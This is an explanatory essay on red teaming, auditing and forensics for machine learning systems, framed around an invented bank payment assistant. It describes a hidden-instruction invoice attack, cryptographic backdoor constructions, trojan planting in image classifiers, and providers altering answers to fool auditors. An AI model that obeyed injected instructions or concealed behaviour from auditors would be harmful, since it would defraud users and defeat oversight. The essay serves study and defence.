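# Offensive, audit and forensic methods for finding failures in machine learning systems

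## Attack, audit and forensic investigation: what each one does

Offensive testing, independent auditing and forensic investigation are three ways of finding out how a machine learning system fails. Offensive testing, or red teaming, is an authorised attempt to make a system fail. In an independent audit, people who did not build the system check it against a stated standard or claim. A forensic investigation reconstructs what a system did and why after an incident, using evidence that others can challenge. The methods come from different professions, and writers on machine learning use the names loosely, so it helps to see all three applied to one system.

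An invented example is a bank's assistant that can make payments. When a customer types "pay the plumber", a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) interprets the request, finds the plumber's invoice among the customer's messages and calls a payment tool. If the payment is above £500 and goes to a new payee, the tool waits for the customer to confirm it on a phone.

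An attacker hired by the bank asks whether she can make the assistant fail. She writes an invoice with a line of white-on-white text telling the assistant to send the money to a different account, and she changes the wording until one version works, which is enough to show that the assistant can fail. An auditor asks how often the assistant fails, and for whom. He submits ten thousand ordinary payment requests, counts the wrong payments, and compares the counts for customers who do and don't write fluent English. An investigator starts from a single payment of £480 that went to an account the customer had never heard of. She wants to know what text the model received at the time, which version of it was running, what the payment tool logged, and whether an odd-looking invoice in the inbox or something else caused the payment.

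None of these answers can replace another. The attacker's invoice proves that the system can be made to fail, but doesn't show how many customers will be affected. An error rate of one in two thousand helps the bank decide how much to set aside for refunds, but it doesn't show whether the Tuesday payment was an ordinary error or a theft. The investigator can explain that payment in full without knowing how many similar ones will follow.

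### The system and its failures

Attackers, auditors and investigators examine the whole machine learning system, which is a trained model together with the data, software, tools, settings and people it works with. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave behind, that developers never deploy a model directly. Even ChatGPT is a larger product with a web interface, input checks and output processing, though its users may think they are talking to a model.

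A single setting can determine what a test finds. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes a dispute over Amazon's face recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress to police mugshots in a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Amazon objected that the ACLU had ignored the 99% confidence threshold it recommended for public safety work. The ACLU answered that it had left the threshold at the product's default of 80%, as a police department might well do. They disagreed about which system the ACLU had tested, and examining the model could not have settled the question. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for judging the whole from one part tested in isolation.

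A failure is behaviour that breaks a stated requirement or causes harm, whether or not anyone attacked the system. The definition includes harm because a system can do exactly what its owner wants and still hurt people. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of SABRE, a flight reservation system that American Airlines ran and that travel agents used to book many airlines' flights. SABRE often listed an American flight first even when it was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system. SABRE therefore met its owner's requirements while harming travellers and rival airlines.

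*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), covers only attacks. It expressly excludes flaws, such as plain inaccuracy, that cause failures with no adversary present. That limit is sensible for a guide to attacks, but these flaws also cause harm, as when a bank customer loses £480 because a system misreads a digit.

Failures also differ in where they start. Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, went through the parts of an AI system and listed what can go wrong in each. Sorted by origin and applied to the bank, their list looks roughly like this:

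| Origin | In the bank's assistant | Where traces may lie |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | Few training examples use a comma as the decimal sign, so €1,50 becomes €150 | The training set and the history of changes to it |
| Wrong objective | Training rewarded completed payments, so the assistant guesses a payee when it should ask | The objective and the other training settings |
| Changed conditions | The bank opens the assistant to businesses, whose invoices look different | A comparison of the training data with current requests |
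| Attack | A stranger's invoice contains hidden instructions | Usage and login records; a digital fingerprint of the model file, in case someone swapped it |
| Integration with other software | The model writes amounts in pounds and the payment tool reads them as pence | Code and logs on both sides of the join |

The rows overlap. Someone who slips false records into the training set is both attacking the system and producing bad data, and the false records may look just like a clerk's mistakes. Some failures fit no row, such as cosmic rays flipping bits in a computer's memory, which Baggili and Behzadan mention.

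### Threat models and access

The result of a simulated attack means little without a threat model, which states whom the tester is imitating, what that attacker wants, and what they know and can do. NIST classifies attacks on predictive systems by much the same criteria. The attacker's goal may be to stop other people from using the system, to make it produce wrong results, or to extract private information from it. Attackers' capabilities range from controlling the training data or source code to only sending queries and reading the answers.

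For the bank, one threat model might be a stranger with no account who wants money, can send invoices to customers, and has never seen the system prompt (the standing instructions that the bank places ahead of every conversation). If the stranger has a cousin in the bank's IT department, a test based on that threat model no longer covers him, because he may be able to edit the documents that the assistant consults. Specifying the adversary matters because, according to NIST, the field has a history of publishing defences that withstood fairly weak adversaries but that more powerful attacks later broke.

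What a tester can learn also depends on her access. With black-box access, she can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds logs, prompts and settings. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its training data. If the bank rents its model from a supplier, a customer has black-box access, the bank has grey-box access, and the supplier can have white-box access.

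Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, work through a close relative of the bank's assistant to show how much turns on this. An assistant at a financial advisory firm spends several weeks steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list five plausible causes:

- someone poisoned the data used to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further for this job;
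- a corrupted entry sat in the store of documents that the assistant searches;
- hidden instructions reached the model through its input;
- the supplier updated the model;
- the checks on the transaction tool were weak.

The firm, with grey-box access, can line up its logs and rerun the components it controls, but it cannot look inside the model. The supplier can test whether poisoned training data explains the behaviour. A regulator investigating the same incident with black-box access has to probe the assistant from outside, or build and study a stand-in model, and can report its findings only with much lower confidence.

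The levels are less strictly ordered than their names suggest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call them idealised because an investigator may have the weights but not the training data, or logs but not the prompts. In the bank's case, the supplier could have all the model's weights without ever having seen the invoice that triggered the payment.

Definitions of these terms also vary. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines grey-box access as a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and puts training data and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. NIST applies the colour labels to what an attacker knows, so someone who knows a model's architecture but not its weights is a grey-box attacker. Under either definition, a "grey-box test" might involve no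 logs. Readers therefore need a list of what the testers had access to, and Casper and colleagues argue that audit results cannot be properly interpreted without one. For example, if the bank's assistant refuses a request, a black-box tester cannot tell whether the model or a separate filter blocked it, and the two call for different repairs.

### Where the three families come from

Red teams began in military planning. The term dates from the United States in the 1960s, where red stood for the Soviet Union in simulated conflicts. WTOP (2026), a Washington news station, credits the US military with helping to popularise the idea during the Cold War by having "enemy" teams challenge its strategies and defences before a real enemy could. A US joint doctrine note, summarised in FAS's *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, recommends keeping the red team separate from the intelligence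 staff in organisation, physical location and thinking, with its own chain of approval, so that the same institutional habits do not shape both groups' conclusions.

Computer security adopted the name for a narrower job. The Forge, an Australian defence site, quotes the field's current definition of it as a group authorised to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation's security. Offensive tests of machine learning are also authorised attacks, but the attackers aren't always separate from the developer. A developer can ask its own staff to attack its model and still learn something from a successful attack. An audit, however, is partly defined by its independence from the developer.

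Auditing in this field comes partly from the study of racial discrimination. Vecchione and colleagues recount that in the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups worked with researchers to document discrimination, when the law did not yet protect civil rights and information was their main means of persuasion. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies in which testers went looking for a home, to measure whether race changed how they were treated. Sandvig and colleagues date the method from these housing studies and do not mention the civic groups. Later researchers often used paper applications instead of testers. In one well-known study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each. Applicants whose names suggested that they were Black received markedly fewer callbacks than equally qualified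 white applicants.

Sandvig and colleagues proposed using this method on the algorithms of internet platforms, and noticed that doing so changes the target. A housing study estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, while an audit of a search engine examines that particular search engine. The word "audit" has since been used much more broadly. Vecchione and colleagues found writers applying it to ordinary measurements of accuracy, to reverse engineering, and to studies in which the researcher changes nothing and simply records results. Brundage and colleagues separate verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or describes the properties of a system or of the company that runs it. Their audits do both and, unlike housing tests, use non-public information. Audits with or without such access fit the definition of an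 independent audit as long as they check against a stated standard or claim, so examining an assistant and reporting some problems is not enough.

Forensic investigation of machine learning grew out of digital forensics, the recovery and analysis of evidence from computers and networks. Because this evidence may end up in court, forensic methods have to meet criteria that ordinary debugging does not. Baggili and Behzadan list four that American courts apply to expert methods: whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has a known error rate, whether it has been published and peer reviewed, and whether the relevant scientists accept it.

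"AI forensics" can mean using AI to help with forensic work, such as sorting through seized files, or investigating AI systems themselves. From here on, it means only the second. Baggili and Behzadan proposed this field in 2019 and defined it as the tools, techniques and protocols for extracting, collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI-enabled systems. In their account, an investigator would want to know what sequence of events led to the failure, where it happened, whether malice was involved, who is responsible and whether anyone could have prevented it.

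Staeves and colleagues object that the definition leaves out cases in which nothing failed. If a fraudster used a bank's assistant to move stolen money, the assistant's records would be evidence even though every payment went where he asked. This is a fair objection to a definition of the whole field, but it matters less to someone who wants to learn how systems fail.

The question each method answers is a safer way to tell the methods apart than when each is used. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish them partly by timing, with auditing before deployment and forensics after an incident. But the housing testers visited landlords who were already in business, and Sandvig and colleagues wanted to study platforms that millions of people were already using. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also require forensic findings to survive a challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute, and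 this does set forensics apart. It is why investigators worry about the order in which they collect evidence and who has handled it.

### What makes assurance interpretable

Someone who was not involved in this work eventually has to decide whether to believe a claim that the bank's assistant is safe. Assurance is interpretable when an outsider like this can trace each safety claim to the evidence for it and to an explanation of the mechanism that makes it true. Engineers sometimes set out the whole trace as a structured argument called a safety case.

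An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) comes close to this meaning when it describes assurance as establishing that human operators can easily analyse and understand a system. But a model can be interpretable without outsiders being able to check claims about it, and the reverse is also possible. For example, the bank could replace its language model with twenty payment rules that fit on a page. Anybody could read them, but nobody outside the bank could check the claim if the bank published nothing about how the rules performed in tests or whether the page matches the software now running.

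The reverse case is more useful. Suppose the bank claims that the assistant never sends more than £500 to a new payee without the customer's confirmation. The confirmation step is ordinary code in the payment tool. An outsider can read that code, look at the test records, check that the assistant has no other way to move money, and accept the claim without understanding how the language model works internally.

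The claim "The assistant ignores instructions hidden in invoices" is harder to establish, because it is about what the model does with text. Ten thousand failed attacks are evidence for it, but without knowing why they failed, no one can say much about whether the next wording will fail too. Casper and colleagues similarly point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning. For claims of this kind, the bank needs to understand something about the model itself or move the protection somewhere people can inspect it, as it did with the £500 rule.

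Traces also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the software around it or its users' habits change. They want every finding to include its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. The claim about the confirmation step holds for the version of the payment tool that the auditors examined, but a routine update could invalidate it.

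Outsiders will never see some of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details of the most capable systems should stay confidential, and propose that auditors with deep access publish their conclusions with one of four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much the auditors had to take on trust. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at the first level and judged the top two not yet feasible. Someone reading a first-level audit of the bank's supplier would therefore be relying on the auditor, who would in turn have relied on much of what the supplier chose to say.

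## What testing can prove in theory

Suppose the auditor submits 1,000 ordinary payment requests to the bank's assistant, and it gets every one right. It may still fail sometimes, and a short calculation limits how often. If the assistant fails on a share p of requests, and the requests are independent of one another, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants the largest p that would still give him a clean run 5% of the time, so he solves

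(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. At any higher failure rate, the auditor would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so statisticians call 3/n an upper bound at 95% confidence.

For 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.3%. If customers use the assistant 10 million times a day, that allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but 1,000 tests can't show that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the auditor would need 30 million clean tests, as many as the requests the bank's customers send in three days.

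The bound also depends on the auditor drawing his tests at random from the requests that customers send. If he writes them all himself in fluent English, he learns only about fluent English requests.

An attacker breaks this assumption deliberately. Suppose one invoice in a billion contains wording that diverts a payment. Random sampling will almost certainly miss it, and the average failure rate is tiny. But an attacker who finds the wording can put it in every invoice she sends, and then the assistant fails every time. The bank also can't apply 3/n to a thousand failed attacks, because one tester's attempts aren't a random sample of what the next attacker will try.

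Engineers met the first of these problems, the sheer number of tests, long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined requirements such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for critical systems on civil aircraft. The figure isn't absurd: it leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Showing that software meets it is another matter. Littlewood and Strigini assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate and that the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is then

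t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, but only a 10% chance of running another 9,000. To have an even chance of running another billion hours without failing, it must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

An observer can reach a stronger conclusion by starting with a stronger belief, but the conclusion then comes mostly from that belief and little from the tests. In one of their examples, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours has to believe roughly that before testing begins. A developer's good record is a weak basis for such a belief. If all ten systems built with a method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, their formula gives the next system an 11 in 12 chance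 of success.

Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because the common faults show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the testing time needed to reach a given average time between failures was 22 times that average after 40 failures and 70 times after 130. Every fix can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to rule that out except to run the repaired program for a long time. The safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

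### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The 3/n bound counts every clean test equally, although some came closer to failure than others. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a request it refuses today may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these near misses to predict failures that hadn't yet occurred in testing.

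Jones and colleagues first estimate each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. They then convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They fit that line and extend it to estimate the score that only one query in, say, 100,000 would reach.

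Suppose, for example, that the worst query in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Extending the line gives about 0.6% for the worst in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000. A developer who had tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably have seen no harmful answers.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the ten highest. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they may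 lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

A forecast that may be off by a factor of ten is still more useful than test results that show no failures. The method can also estimate the chance that at least one query produces a harmful answer, which may be high even when each query is very unlikely to do so. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

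Most of these results measure how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence, because that is easy to compute from the probabilities the model assigns to words. This measure doesn't count other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

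The forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers, and deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. The line is fitted to only ten points, so a different sample of queries can change the forecast noticeably. The method also needs failures that come in degrees, with some queries nearly triggering them. Someone who plants a failure can make sure that no query nearly triggers it.

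### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model, but it can get any application approved by slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and could sell this service to applicants. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether the bank could ever detect the backdoor.

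Their first construction defeats black-box testing and works on any classifier. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message but anyone can check the signature. The company adds code alongside the loan model that treats one part of each application as a message and checks whether another part is a valid signature for it. Ordinary applications fail this check, and the loan model decides as usual. If the signature is valid, the added code approves the loan.

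The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the two versions differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The proof covers every testing strategy whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, so choosing test cases more cleverly won't help. An inspector who can read the model might still notice the signature check, because this construction doesn't hide it.

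The second construction remains undetectable even under that inspection, but only for certain simple networks. In one of these, a single hidden layer computes cosines of random combinations of the inputs, and training adjusts only the output weights. The company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing them from a distribution that looks normal but contains a secret periodic pattern. Adding the secret key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, which reverses the model's decision.

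No efficient algorithm can distinguish this network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data, unless it can also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. A similar construction for another kind of one-layer network, whose ReLU units output zero for negative inputs, relies on the assumed difficulty of finding a planted clique, a group of points that are all connected to one another in a large random graph.

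If the cryptographic assumptions hold, these results rule out a general-purpose scanner that can reliably tell whether any given finished model contains a backdoor. They also make it harder to certify that a finished model resists small malicious changes to its input, because a model that resists them perfectly may be indistinguishable from one that fails on a slightly altered version of every input. The results don't show that real models contain undetectable backdoors, or that cruder ones are hard to find.

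Goldwasser and colleagues discuss some defences that don't depend on detection:

- The company could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training program. This works only if somebody also guarantees the random numbers, for instance by having the bank supply them. It doesn't suit a bank that is paying for the company's expertise as well as its computers, because then there is no agreed program to check.
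- The bank could average the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of each input. This neutralises triggers smaller than the alterations, but a company that knows their size can build a larger trigger, and heavy averaging makes the model less accurate.
- The bank could train the model a little further and hope to disrupt the backdoor. The signature-based version can be built to survive this. Whether the white-box versions can be too was left open.

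*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to a wider class of networks, including language models, using a powerful cryptographic technique for scrambling programs. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that the technique is far from practical and that even the honest models in that setting must contain scrambled circuits. They also report that in the 2022 lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger malicious inputs than the key provides, so the backdoor is still undetectable but gives its owner no special power.

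Bogdanov and colleagues instead propose a construction that works for deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences by too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The owner of the key can change any input substantially while barely changing the output.

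Honest and tampered networks are statistically close here, so even someone with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. This is because honest networks of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find one, again under standard cryptographic assumptions. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that a developer can therefore also use the key honestly, by producing such a pair to prove that it trained the network.

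None of these proofs covers the image classifiers that companies ordinarily use. However, in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) built backdoors for two common types of image classifier and conjectured that these backdoors are undetectable in practice.

### When the audited party recognises the auditor

Concealment can be much simpler if the company under audit knows which queries come from the auditor. The company can then send the auditor different answers from the ones its customers get, without any cryptography.

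Most of the theory concerns fairness audits. Suppose a regulator sends a bank's loan model 1,000 invented applications, half from men and half from women, and compares the approval rates. Researchers call equal rates demographic parity. If the model approves 60% of the men and 50% of the women, the bank can close the gap by changing 50 of the women's refusals to approvals before it replies, while leaving its decisions about real customers the same.

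*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with only one audit interface cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. A bank that knows which queries and measure the regulator will use can check its own result first. It sends the real answers if they pass, and otherwise sends altered answers that pass and look consistent with one another. The regulator cannot tell the altered answers from those of an honest, fair bank, so it learns only that the interface complies.

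Getting around this problem requires a further assumption or source of information. For example, *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), following earlier work by Yan and Zhang, assumes that the bank can't change an answer once it has given it. The auditor considers every model of a known type that agrees with the answers so far, and works out how much the fairness score could vary among them. If this range is small enough, the bank can switch only to models with nearly the same score. But the range shrinks only if answers to some queries constrain answers to others. If the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the auditor can see 1,000 of them and still not know for certain how it will treat the next application.

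The auditor can also use what she already knows about plausible answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) considers a platform that receives all the queries at once, computes its real answers and then alters them for the auditor. She compares the replies with what she would expect for that set of cases, and must never accuse an honest platform. How much cheating she can catch therefore depends on how good her expectations are.

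A more concrete version of this idea is to mix in some queries whose true answers the auditor has found by another route, such as the bank's public service. Security engineers call such planted items canaries. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) gives the chance of catching a manipulation as

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where the bank changes m of its n answers, the auditor has k canaries, and q is the probability that each canary is effectively present. In the loan example, m/n is 50/1,000, or 5%. If q is 1, ten canaries catch the bank 40% of the time and fifty catch it 92% of the time. If q is only one half, fifty canaries catch it 72% of the time.

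These figures hold only if the bank is as likely to alter a canary as any other answer, but a bank that can recognise the canaries will leave them unaltered. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits* therefore proposes a protocol that stops the provider from tailoring its changes to the audit set. Without such protection, the 3/n bound also fails, because the auditor may have tested a system that no customer uses.

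### The argument over black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. The 3/n bound is a guarantee that depends on such assumptions. They are reasonable for an auditor counting ordinary payment errors at a cooperative bank, but not for one worried about attackers, rare failures or a dishonest bank. The case for deeper access is therefore strongest where failures are rare and severe.

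With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, and use this to guide the search for failures. Many black-box attacks use the same method indirectly, by finding a malicious input on an open model and trying it on the closed one. An auditor with the weights can also attack the model's internal representations directly, where some hidden failures are easier to trigger. Another option is to train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability the developer tried to remove comes back.

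Reading a model's internals may even provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users by adapting its answers to their politics. Black-box tests could only collect examples in which it didn't. Finding that nobody could work out the user's politics from the model's internal state would be much stronger evidence. However, Casper and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have managed such thorough analyses only for simple tasks.

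They also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. Researchers with access to widely used training sets have found hateful and abusive material in them that others had overlooked. An auditor who knows what the developer has already tested can test other things.

Google took the opposite position while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021. It claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as auditing inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. The more serious objection is about security, since a developer that gives outsiders its weights may lose trade secrets, and a leaked model could help people who want to misuse it. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard.

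A technical safeguard is to keep the model's weights on the developer's servers and let auditors run their analyses remotely. Auditors could develop tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. Some internal measurements would still let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and designing an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open research problem.

As a physical safeguard, auditors can work in a secure room at the developer's site. The International Atomic Energy Agency, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, already works on site at nuclear facilities. Legal safeguards could be modeled on those in financial auditing, where contracts include penalties for leaks and the law restricts conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire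 them.

These replies show that secure access is feasible in principle, but developers may not grant it. Casper and colleagues expect them to resist unless the law requires it, since a deeper audit may expose weaknesses and create legal liability. As of January 2024, every publicly known external audit of a leading model had been black-box. Even full access wouldn't let auditors detect the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues. Access may help more with flaws that are less well hidden, so researchers have to measure how much, for example by hiding an objective in a model and seeing which auditors find it.

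### Models simple enough to check completely

Some models are simple enough that nobody needs to sample their behaviour. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare a new model f with a reference model f₀ that people already consider safe, and look for the input on which the two disagree most. They call the size of that disagreement the maximum deviation:

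max D(f(x), f₀(x)), over all inputs x in C

D measures the difference between two outputs. C, the certification set, should contain every input the model might receive, however unlikely. For a medical model, it could include a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. For the bank, f might be a new loan model and f₀ the credit score it has relied on for decades.

The calculation is exact when both models are decision trees, which sort each case through a series of questions until it reaches a "leaf" with a fixed output. All inputs that reach the same pair of leaves, one in each tree, get the same pair of outputs, so a computer needs to compare each pair of leaves only once and can skip pairs that no input in C can reach. If the new tree has 20 leaves and the reference has 10, the computer makes at most 200 comparisons, even if C contains billions of possible applications.

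Additive models, whose score is a sum of separate contributions from inputs such as age and income, also allow an exact answer. Wherever the reference model's output is constant, the computer can find the highest and lowest value of each contribution separately, then add up the highs to get the maximum score and the lows to get the minimum.

Because the maximum ignores how likely each input is, it also covers the inputs an attacker would look for. A trigger that made a small decision tree approve a hopeless loan application would produce a large deviation if C included the application with the trigger and the reference model would have rejected it.

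A large deviation doesn't prove that the new model is dangerous, however, because the model may have found a useful pattern that the old one missed. Wei and colleagues therefore treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate and want experts to examine the input that produced it. A small deviation is reassuring only to the extent that the reference model is safe.

The method also weakens quickly as models become more complex. For ensembles of many trees, Wei and colleagues can calculate limits on the maximum deviation but cannot always find its exact value. For neural networks, they offer only general-purpose search that treats the model as a black box. The bank could use the exact method on a loan model built as a decision tree, but not on the language model that reads its customers' invoices.

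## Experiments with deliberately planted failures

Suppose the bank's auditor spends a week looking for faults in the payment assistant and finds three. These may be all of the faults or only a tenth of them. He can't tell which because nobody has a complete list of the faults, and any he missed will go unnoticed until a customer loses money.

The bank can also measure his skill by making twenty copies of the assistant, planting a different fault in each and asking him to find them. If he finds twelve, he has missed 40%. Field work can't produce this rate because no one has a full list of the faults.

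A planted-failure experiment usually has four steps:

1. Researchers train a model to misbehave in a particular way and check that it really does.
2. They keep the fault secret from the investigators. Many also train the model not to admit to it, since a model that confesses when asked would make the test too easy.
3. They fix what the investigators may use and how long they have.
4. They compare the investigators' answers with the truth.

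Some experiments mix in models without a fault. Otherwise an auditor who declared every model faulty would get a perfect score.

The measured rate is imprecise when few faults are planted. If the auditor finds all five faults in a test, the calculation behind the 3/n bound still allows a true miss rate of up to 45%, since (1 − 0.45)^5 is about 0.05. The bound also applies only to faults like the planted ones, and the main dispute about the method is whether natural faults are like them.

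### Trojans in an image classifier

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) used planted faults to test whether interpretability tools, which are meant to show people how a model works, help them find bugs they don't already know about.

The researchers planted 12 trojans in ResNet-50, a widely used classifier that sorts images into 1,000 categories, by training it further on data in which they had tampered with a small share of the images. For four of the trojans, they pasted a small picture into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label, so that the model learned, for instance, to classify any image with a smiley face as a bullfrog. For another four, they redrew whole images in the style of a texture such as elephant skin. For the last four, they only relabelled photographs that already contained a certain object,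 so that the model classified images containing a fork as cicadas.

The pasted pictures then fooled the model 92% to 98% of the time, the textures 82% to 100%, and the everyday objects only 31% to 43%. The model's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model's decision. The test images already contained the trigger, so the tools only had to highlight it. Most still struggled to outperform a simple edge detector, which marks the outlines in an image without using any information about the model.

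An investigator looking for an unknown bug wouldn't have those images. Feature synthesis tools don't need them, because they build an image from scratch that pushes the model towards a chosen answer. If the model has learned to label forks as cicadas, an image built to produce the answer "cicada" may look something like a fork.

Casper and colleagues tested nine such tools, two of them their own, with 1,000 people. Each group of 100 saw the pictures from one tool, or from all nine together, and tried to pick each trigger from a list of eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time. The nine tools together did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. None of the tools generally worked for the textures. TABOR was among the worst performers, although it was built specifically to recover trojans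 and had worked for its developers on triggers of a few pixels.

Real investigators would probably do worse than these volunteers, because they wouldn't have eight options to choose from and wouldn't know which of the 1,000 categories to build pictures for.

The benchmark became a competition in 2024, with four secret trojans added to the original twelve. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the entry with the second-highest average score. Its method reconstructs a rough trigger, describes it in words, and has an image generator redraw it more clearly. Of 100 people who saw the results and again chose from eight options, 92% recognised the clownfish and 88% the sandwich, but only 3% recognised the apple. The average was 45% across the twelve original trojans and 12.5% for the four textures, the rate expected from guessing. Most other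 entrants also did poorly on the textures. All the competitors knew the twelve original triggers in advance.

### Nineteen thousand models

Twelve trojans in one classifier are too few to give a stable rate. The TrojAI programme, described in a final report by Reese and colleagues, was much larger. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started it in 2020 to find trojans in models that organisations get from others. Its evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from malware detectors with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion parameters.

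The competing teams submitted software, and NIST determined their official scores by running it on models the teams never saw. For practice, each team received other models from the same round, labelled as clean or trojaned.

The main metric was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

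Two approaches came to dominate. Weight analysis never runs the model. It computes statistics of the weights, such as their average and spread in each layer, and trains a classifier on the labelled examples to tell clean models from trojaned ones. Reese and colleagues report these results for one such method:

| Round | Task | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 |
| 13 | Object detection in images | 0.75 |
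| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 |
| 15 | Language processing | 0.95 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 |
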